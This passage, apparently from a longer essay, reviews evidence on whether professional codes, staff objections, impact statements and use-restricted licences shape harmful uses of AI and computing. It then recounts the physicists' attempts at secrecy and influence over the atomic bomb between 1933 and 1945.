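If norms limit the replacement excuse, a professional code might help by stating the norm clearly. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it to guide decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that the culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

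Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting user data, copying code and being honest with customers. The researchers had adapted most of the situations from questions that programmers had posted online. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any situation, for students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. Based on the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) would have written software to cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%).

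With about 50 professionals in each group, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 27 percentage points. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the study measured what the code adds to a general reminder to behave well. Several earlier studies in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against the ACM code having a large effect on people's decisions, but only weak evidence that it has no effect.

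News of a real scandal may have more influence. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case said they would write the cheating software, compared with about a quarter of the others. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see how their own decisions resemble notorious cases. This is worth trying, but the study didn't randomise who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

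All these answers were also hypothetical. The study used invented ethical decisions partly because people in early interviews were uncomfortable discussing ones they had faced themselves. Engineers at Volkswagen did raise objections to the software, but with management rather than the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

### What staff object to and feel able to do

Surveys of AI researchers show that their objections depend heavily on how the work will be used. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. They objected much less to other military work, particularly logistics. They had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest,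 moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and high trust in scientific and international organisations.

Around the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals in the United States and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The two results are compatible, because a Pentagon project can be anything from basic research to a weapon. Employers can therefore try to avoid a staff revolt by describing a project in general terms, and staff who want to organize opposition have good reason to find out exactly what the project is for.

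Both surveys are dated, because they came before ChatGPT and before the large AI companies took on much of their current military work, and many of today's staff joined later. They also share a weakness with the July 1945 poll of Chicago's atomic scientists, which recorded what people thought should happen but not what they would give up to bring it about.

Interviews can reveal more about what people do about their objections. For a 2023 study, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to military use and surveillance, and some people doubted whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because they feared for their position or their organisation rewarded other things.

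Many of these engineers thought that product managers made the decisions and had to be convinced first. Product managers decide which features a team builds and when they ship. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, presented in June 2026, Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in similar roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. The managers didn't think they had the final say, and saw their job as upholding standards that senior leaders had set.

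Engineers look to product managers, and product managers look to executives. Each group has reason to think that its own objection won't decide the outcome, like the participants in Bonn, who each had to guess what seven others would do. Smith and colleagues also found that uncertainty about who was responsible held managers back.

The managers could take some steps on their own, such as reviewing a product for problems or protecting users' data. More demanding steps, such as auditing a system or delaying its release, needed their superiors' support. Where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely. Executives may matter far more than staff, but the survey recorded leadership and practices at the same time, so it can't show that one caused the other. For example, careful managers may seek out careful companies,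 as Schneider and colleagues' results on sorting suggest. Many respondents also used generative AI in their work but didn't develop it, so their answers may not apply to the people who train frontier models.

Some staff act on their concerns earlier, while still designing something. In *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 69 people who develop AI and found that surprises in their work often led them to imagine its distant consequences. Those who imagined mostly good outcomes kept developing their ideas with few constraints and left moral problems to separate, standardised safeguards. People who imagined harm built limits into their ideas, and the limits sometimes gave them new ones.

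This suggests a partial way around the Collingridge dilemma, since developers who imagine harm early can act while their designs are still easy to change. But the evidence comes from developers' own accounts, which may overstate how much their worries changed a design. The interviewers also did not follow the finished products to see whether the limits stayed in place or affected users.

### Who organises

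Product managers who needed support for costly steps might have got it from colleagues instead of executives. Collective action of this kind was rare among American technology workers until recently. Anway's *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* reports counts from Collective Action in Tech, an organisation that records workplace campaigns in the industry. The organisation recorded one action in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. These figures cover many kinds of worker and grievance. Better record-keeping may explain part of the growth, but it is unlikely to explain all of an increase this large.

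J. S. Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo studied why well-paid professionals had joined the tech labour movement. People had long considered American tech workers unlikely to take part in one, according to MIT DUSP's *JS Tan ILR Review Article*. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), which draws on interviews with 44 tech workers who organise, cites Tan, Luka and Mazo's main finding that activism over social issues predicts organising over labour issues.

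If protests over how work is used lead to later disputes over pay or unions, a protest over a military contract could matter even when the contract goes ahead. Staff who sign a petition together learn who agrees with them and how management responds, and they can use that knowledge in a later dispute. If they form a union, it would give them more leverage the next time they object to how customers use their work. But protests may predict later labor disputes without causing them, because some companies may employ more politically active people, who would protest about weapons and form unions in any case.

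Interviews with organisers can't settle this, because they leave out people who shared the objections but never organised. Some of those people may have thought organising was too dangerous or wouldn't work. Abdalla found wide disagreement about how risky and how effective different kinds of protest are, along with some appetite for more radical action. That disagreement is an obstacle because a strike requires many people to judge at the same time that it is worth the risk. The Bonn experiments suggest people hold back when they doubt others will join them.

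## Tracing published research and released models into later uses

The experiments and surveys follow people only until they decide whether to do the work. If they publish it, other people decide how to use it, and the only way to learn what those people chose is to trace the paper or model after its release. The largest attempt to do this covers computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Nature*, 2025) linked more than 19,000 computer vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

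### From vision papers to surveillance patents

The team started with papers from 1990 to 2020 at the field's leading conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. They found the patents that cited these papers using an existing database of patents' citations to scientific papers. Manual checks showed that over 99% of the database's links were correct, but that it missed about 22% of citations. They then searched the patents for 57 words, such as "surveillance", "prisoner", "pedestrian" and "face". They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of these words, and a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

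A word search of patents can't show what the original researchers had in mind, so six members of the team read 100 papers from 2010 to 2020 line by line, along with 100 patents that cited them. For each document, they recorded the most personal kind of data it dealt with. Half the documents had more than one reader, and the readers discussed disagreements until they agreed on a code.

| Most personal kind of data | Papers | Patents |
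|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

In total, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with data about people. The readers also looked for designs that kept the data entirely under the control of the person it described. They found none, although the papers rarely mentioned where the data would go.

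Surveillance patents also cited more papers over time. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent cited, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers, leaving out the last two years because patents take three or four years to appear. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of that rise came from growth in patenting generally, since the number would still have grown three and a half times if the share had stayed at 50%.

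The research cited in surveillance patents came from many institutions, not just a few specialised laboratories. At 74% of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were cited in at least one surveillance patent. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the study's authors works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the largest sources.

### When "object" means a person

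Some papers fell into the "unspecified" row because vision researchers call anything a program picks out of an image an "object", and they often include people. One paper defined the word to cover parts of the human body as well as the things people handle. Another was presented as improving object classification, and its text never mentioned people, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the classes. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, argues that this usage makes it easier to separate a method from what it does to people.

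Kalluri and colleagues call such language obfuscating. The word may suggest more intent than they can show, since "object detection" is the ordinary name of the task and a student can use it without thinking about surveillance. Whatever the motive, anyone who searched these papers for a mention of people would not find one.

### How much the patents prove

The study's definition of surveillance is very broad, covering the gathering of or attention to any data that someone could connect to another person. This would include a car that detects pedestrians to avoid them. The 57 listed words include "hand", "office", "purchase" and "recommend". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But a paper counts as used in surveillance if just one patent citing it contains one listed word,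 so papers with more citing patents are more likely to be counted by mistake. If 30% of patents unrelated to surveillance contained a listed word, a paper cited by five of these unrelated patents would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being counted. The 79% is therefore a poor guide to how much vision research serves surveillance in the everyday sense of police cameras and border control. CSET, the Georgetown centre that surveyed AI professionals, used a narrower definition in its own study of vision papers, centred on algorithms such as facial recognition. It noted that only a small part of the field may bear on any particular concern.

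Companies also patent many things they never build, so a patent doesn't show that a technology was deployed. And a patent may cite a paper only as background, or to explain how the invention differs from it. Kalluri and colleagues reply that their figures are probably too low, because the database misses some citations, the search covered only the abstracts of some patents, and surveillance companies hide much of what they do. This is a fair answer to the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't address what would have happened without a particular researcher's work. Surveillance patents draw on nearly the whole field, so a company that couldn't use one researcher's method would probably have many others to choose from.

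The study is more informative about intentions. Researchers often say that bad actors misused their work in ways nobody could have expected. Kalluri and colleagues answer that they relied on uses described in the papers and patents themselves. This is convincing up to a point for the 71 papers about bodies or body parts. Their authors knew that the method would analyse people, but someone who wrote about detecting pedestrians may have been thinking of road safety, not policing.

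### What authors said they foresaw

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, required every author to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors in effect opted out, as did 25% of those doing theoretical work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Only 19.3% discussed privacy, a category that included surveillance, and some of those authors expected their work to improve privacy. Only 24% indicated who should deal with possible harms.

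Some authors wrote that they had only improved on existing technology, so they were unlikely to make misuse easier. *Light Cones For Vision* (2026) makes the same argument. It grants that surveillance systems could use its method but says the method brings no unique risk beyond standard computer vision. This is a version of the replacement excuse that Falk and colleagues tested in Bonn. It may be true of each paper alone, but surveillance patents cited about 1,840 papers from the 2010s.

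Researchers who thought carefully about misuse could predict it correctly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It listed misinformation, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the likely abuses. The prediction about misinformation was accurate but didn't prevent the misuse. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) recounts that by 2024 OpenAI had itself identified foreign adversaries using its systems for disinformation.

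Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote too soon after the conference to tell whether the statements changed anyone's later research. But they found that most authors had probably written them at the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule late. By then it is hard to change course, as Collingridge warned. Researchers may rarely deliberate even when they can see the danger. In the papers on autonomous cyberattacks that *Recognition Without Mitigation* reviewed, 44% of authors stated both harms and benefits, but only 7% recorded weighing them and reaching a decision.

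The conference's ethics review had more force because it could affect whether a paper appeared. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Thirteen is a small number compared with the 1,898 accepted papers, and the rejected authors could still publish elsewhere.

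NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. The version reproduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) asks authors to point out any "direct path" to harmful applications. Under guidance reproduced in *Express Language Modeling* (2026), authors needn't mention, for example, that a generic way of optimising neural networks might help someone make deepfakes faster. This exemption is sensible for a single paper because the harm is so remote. But Kalluri and colleagues found that surveillance patents also cite work from general subfields such as computer graphics, which a question about direct paths would seldom catch.

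### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some researchers try to limit the harmful uses they predict. *ReGraph* (2026) describes a system for recognising what people's hands are doing and warns that it could help employers monitor workers. Its authors released only research code and models trained on 33 kinds of hand movement. Other researchers rely on a licence. The licence for the image collection in *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) prohibits biometric uses, but the collection's creators concede that a determined adversary could ignore the terms.

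"Responsible AI" licences apply the same idea to whole models. Anyone may download the model, but the licence forbids certain uses, such as harassment or disinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, about 12% had use restrictions and 62% had ordinary open-source licences.

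McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from a menu of clauses. Developers often chose to prohibit disinformation but less often chose clauses about warfare, injury or death. The researchers suspect that developers found it hard to imagine a text or image generator being used for warfare or to injure or kill people.

Nobody knows how often users obey these licences. Software can detect that a product contains licensed code, but it is much worse at detecting what the product is for. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", especially for small teams that can't afford to investigate.

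Even a developer who discovers a breach may be unable to do much about it. Henderson and Lemley found many violations, but as of December 2024 no developer had gone to court over one, and the most any had done was suspend accounts. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would help, because a licence usually depends on copyright, which probably doesn't cover the numbers that make up a trained model. A contract might still bind the person who agreed to it, but not someone else who later obtains the model's output.

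Their clearest example is Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator. Its licence bars harassment and exploitation, yet many people used it to make fake sexual images of real people without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney eventually sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The law let the city act without relying on the developers.

The best-known breach involved Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models, whose terms prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version into a tool for intelligence work. They had described the tool in a published paper, but the paper doesn't show that any military unit used it. Meta said the use was unauthorised, though it had no way to recall copies that had already been downloaded. Within days, the company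 announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security.

Stricter enforcement would probably have made little difference to the Chinese project, because other capable models were available. McDuff and colleagues list Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the models without use restrictions. The terms were more likely to restrain American agencies and contractors, which have lawyers and reasons to comply, but Meta waived the terms for those users. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control over its use because it can cut off a customer.

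### Researchers who change direction

Researchers who learn how their field's work is used can change what they do next. Abeba Birhane, an author of the surveillance study, told Trinity College Dublin that vision researchers could refuse projects on grounds of conscience, protest together or switch to studying the field's ethics. A few have done something similar, including Joseph Redmon, who created a popular object detector and stopped doing vision research in 2020.

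In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe such a change in unusual detail. All three were beginning graduate degrees and working to make AI more capable when they read the surveillance study. At about the same time, they were following news reports of armies using computer vision in war. They began to ask whether their research would contribute to oppression. Senior colleagues advised them to build "ethical" versions of the same technologies, and some warned that others might see them as merely the "ethics person". They found more support in a group based at Stanford's education school, and now do critical research that combines computer science with other disciplines.

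Their account draws on 16 hours of recorded discussion among themselves, so it is good evidence of how they understood their own choices, but not of how common such choices are. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, looked at about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found no clear trend in the share of their content that concerned ethics or society. If many researchers had changed direction as these three did, that share should have risen, unless the field's growth hid it. No one knows whether the projects they left went ahead without them, but if the experiments on immoral work are a guide, people with fewer objections took their places.

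These studies offer little evidence that a stated intention changes later use when nobody enforces it. Authors stated what they wanted in impact statements and licences, and users who wanted something else mostly went ahead. The exceptions involved someone with the power to refuse or punish: conference organisers who could reject a paper, a company that could close an account, or a city that could sue. The studies may miss some successes, because a company that read a licence and quietly dropped a product would leave no patent, lawsuit or news story.

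## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945

Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb long before anyone could build one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled from Berlin to London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and soon warned the British government about explosives thousands of times stronger than ordinary ones. Over the next twelve years, he and his colleagues tried to keep the key results secret, then to build the bomb before Germany did, and finally to influence how governments used it.

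### Keeping the results secret

In a chain reaction, a neutron hits an atomic nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable and suspected that Szilard was after money. Ord finds in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the patent had almost no effect. It played no part when Britain recognised the importance of nuclear weapons in 1939, and it couldn't stop the Soviet physicist Lev Landau from having the same idea in 1934.

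In January 1939, news reached New York that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep quiet about this possibility. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned uranium research but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in mid-March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

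Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication because most of the group wanted to. Szilard and his friends then tried to organise a pact under which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

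Joliot's team refused to withhold its results. It believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as it knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. In April it reported that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted a British physicist and three German scientists to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

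Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success". Only one more team had to join, and its refusal was enough to end the pact, as the theory of secrecy among many publishers predicts. But success would probably have brought a delay of months at most. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction was possible within about a week of one another. An American news service had described an explosive chain reaction in February, before the first French paper appeared.

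Secrecy worked better a year later. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, then persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay another. Turner had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, which could also undergo fission. He didn't realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a paper on the first step of this process, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors and proposed that a committee of physicists review papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on the subject. The government took no part. When Szilard had asked it for help in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

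German troops were overrunning France at the time, which made physicists more willing to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also easier to enforce than Szilard's pact, which had depended on every laboratory choosing to stay silent, because an editor could refuse to print a paper whatever its author wanted.

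### Whether the secrecy slowed Germany

The most famous claim that the censorship made a difference concerns graphite. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, can both serve as moderators, but graphite was plentiful and heavy water was extremely scarce. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he agreed after George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, took Szilard's side. Germany relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced this reliance, and Weart suggests that publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

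Ord also gives a good reason to doubt this. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have read a paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, more closely, but it's hard to be confident they would have acted on it.

Newer research weakens the claim further. Park, Herzele and Koeth, in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), conclude that the German physicist Walther Bothe was right about German graphite, which was impractical for a reactor. Historians used to say he had measured it wrongly. German manufacturers made graphite from coal, which left in more boron, a strong neutron absorber. American manufacturers could start from petroleum and get a purer product. Fermi's figure therefore wouldn't have corrected a mistake, though it might still have persuaded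 German officials to pay for purer graphite.

The dates are uncertain too. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* says Germany abandoned graphite in 1942. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the army's choice of heavy water in May 1940, but they also say the choice rested on Bothe's measurement, which came later. If May 1940 is right, Fermi's result hardly had time to influence the choice.

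Turner's paper is a slightly better case for secrecy, though withholding it probably affected the Soviet Union rather than Germany. German physicists worked out the plutonium route independently in 1940 and did little with it. Soviet physicists learned of it only from spies in 1943, so publication might have let them start up to three years earlier. But they had overlooked the Berkeley paper for just as long, so they might have missed Turner's too. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

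### Building the bomb first

While Szilard was trying to hide the science from Germany, he was urging America to develop it. In August 1939, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned that Germany might be working on a bomb and asked for research money. Roosevelt set up a committee in response, but it approved only $6,000 and achieved little. Many accounts still trace the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, to this letter. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) instead concludes that Szilard's effort came to little and that a British report two years later was decisive. Ord's spending figures support this conclusion, with $15 million over the first three years and $1.8 billion over the next three.

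The British report grew out of a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from the Nazis, wrote in early 1940. A French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need at least 13 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. Frisch and Peierls realised that a bomb could use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, and calculated that a pound or two might be enough. Their figure was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb seem feasible.

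Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their memorandum on the atomic bomb to the British government in secret. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. They said Britain should start work at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. Founders of some AI companies have since made a similar argument for building dangerous technology first.

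This memorandum probably changed events more than anything else the physicists tried. It led to a British committee, which reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The head of the American committee filed the report away. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. He won over Lawrence, and Roosevelt approved a far larger effort that autumn. American physicists had not considered a fast-neutron bomb in the two years before the British told them about it. The first bomb was ready only a month before Japan surrendered, so without the memorandum the war might well have ended before America had one.

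Frisch and Peierls had proposed the bomb as a deterrent against Germany. They influenced whether it was built in time to be used in the war, but not what it was used for. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield, whose account of AI activism appears above, treats the American bomb programme as a warning. The German government decided against a large programme in 1942, so America had no rival in the race and only brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Belfield argues that in peacetime Congress would have been less willing to spend 0.4% of national income on a bomb in a single year. If the weapon had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the prospects for international control might have been much better. The estimate of a decade is a guess, since Britain already knew how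 to make a bomb and the Soviet Union had physicists who could work it out.

Ord thinks the physicists' fear was reasonable. Germany had an official project early on and enough industry to attempt a bomb, as its expensive V-2 rocket programme showed. The physicists most feared that Hitler alone would have the weapon, and an Allied bomb did reduce that danger. Belfield also accepts that joining the project was arguably right given what people knew at the time, so the two disagree less about 1940 than they first appear to.

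It is harder to say whether the fear was still reasonable in 1944. Popp and colleagues conclude that a German uranium bomb was never feasible, and that a few plutonium bombs would have been barely possible even if Germany had started a major effort by mid-1940. Some signs of this were public. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many leading physicists clearly had time for other subjects. Peierls surveyed German journals in the early years of the war and found the results reassuring. In March 1944, Oppenheimer told a security officer that a new German paper seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but that it could be a trick.

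Nobody could rule out a German bomb from journals alone. Reviewers in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* argue that America could do so confidently only after its agents reached German scientists. Ord is surprised that Britain and America spied so little on the German project until late in the war, given that it was the main reason for their own. Popp and colleagues point out that by then the American programme was so large that nobody seriously considered stopping it.

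### Did German physicists hold back?

If German physicists deliberately avoided building a bomb, they would be a rare example of scientists preventing the use of a weapon by refusing to develop it. Historians disagree about whether they did. Preston (2017) contrasts Thomas Powers, who is fairly sympathetic to the idea, with critics who blame the physicists' incompetence for the failure. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the subject, thinks the physicists did what they could with limited resources. According to Walker, the army saw little need for a wonder weapon while it was winning, and couldn't wait for one once it began to lose.

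Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's view that the German physicists tried hard. Nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, and Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, devoted only half a page of a 42-page report to explosives. British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima, and the recordings show that the scientists understood very little about how a bomb worked. They had no design to hide, though they may have chosen not to look for one.

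Some evidence suggests that German physicists showed restraint. Heisenberg helped to block the removal of a particle accelerator from occupied Copenhagen, and Wolfgang Gentner kept the German project from using another in Paris. Either machine could have produced small amounts of plutonium for study. But both men may simply have wanted to protect foreign colleagues, and Popp et al. leave their motives open. The army never asked for a bomb design, so even eager physicists would probably have struggled to get a major programme.

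### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat had doubts about the Manhattan Project before he learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally that was losing thousands of soldiers every day in the war against Germany. Bohr added to his doubts by talking about a future nuclear arms race.

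When Rotblat asked to leave late that year, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, produced a thick file. It contained allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily showed that agents had invented the conversations in it, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. He agreed to tell nobody why he was leaving and to use the cover story about his wife. A box of all his research notes and letters then disappeared from a train, and he never got it back.

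Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Several thousand scientists worked on the project across the country, and the first large plutonium reactor had started up in September 1944. His resignation might have mattered mainly by prompting others, but he did not make it public. Even a public resignation would probably have moved few people. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

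A few other people had much more power to delay the bomb. The plutonium weapon needed explosives that would rapidly squeeze the metal inward, and Ord thinks the project probably couldn't have developed them in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. All three stayed, but if they had left in early 1944, the Nagasaki bomb might not have been ready before the war ended. The Hiroshima bomb had a simpler design and would probably still have been ready.

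### Trying to influence how governments used it

Roosevelt limited scientists' influence on policy before the Manhattan Project began. In 1941, Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, told him that British scientists gave advice on how to use an atomic bomb. Roosevelt chose to leave those decisions to a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the physicists to work only on building it. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because the physicists had thought about the consequences far more than the politicians had.

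Bohr had the best access to political leaders of anyone who tried to influence how the bomb was used. He proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping the Allies could agree on joint control and avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright and, according to *The atomic bomb* (2017), came to think that the authorities should detain Bohr as a security risk.

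Roosevelt's later actions suggest that Bohr had not convinced him, although Ord writes that he had. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on the physicists' attempts to influence policy. According to the report, Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed with him, but a month later signed a secret agreement with Churchill to keep the project hidden and put Bohr under surveillance. Bohr's plan might have failed anyway, because it needed Stalin's cooperation. The Allies would have lost little by trying it, though, since Soviet spies were already sending home the bomb's secrets.

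Szilard next tried to reach Roosevelt. According to CERN Courier, Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in March 1945 asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died in April. In May, Szilard met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and proposed that scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes later wrote that Szilard's manner and wish to take part in policymaking "made an unfavorable impression on me". By Szilard's account, Byrnes also said that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

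Opposition then grew at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard worked. In June, a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb without killing anyone. As Kimball Smith (1976) explains in *Case study*, Franck's group and Szilard hoped this would both persuade Japan to surrender and preserve the moral authority America would need to negotiate international control after the war.

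That same month, the committee advising on the bomb's use asked its scientific panel whether such a demonstration could work. The panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory. They considered several proposals and reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war.

In July, Compton had the laboratory's scientists polled on how America should use the bomb. The 150 who replied chose among five options:

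| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but don't use it in the war | 11% |
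| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 2% |

Both sides could quote these results. About 83% wanted some kind of demonstration, but 87% chose an option that allowed full use if necessary. The most popular answer was the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from an explosion over empty land to an attack on a naval base. The poll covered only Chicago, where most of the urgent work was over, and not Los Alamos.

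A few days later, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and had refused them, and to consider the risk of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord says Byrnes stopped it, while others blame Groves, who held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe. According to Ord, the petition's main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signers.

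The Allies did warn Japan in late July, but they said nothing about a new kind of weapon and repeated their demand for unconditional surrender. Nothing suggests that the petition influenced this warning. Officials hoped the bomb would spare them an invasion and end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share in governing Japan.

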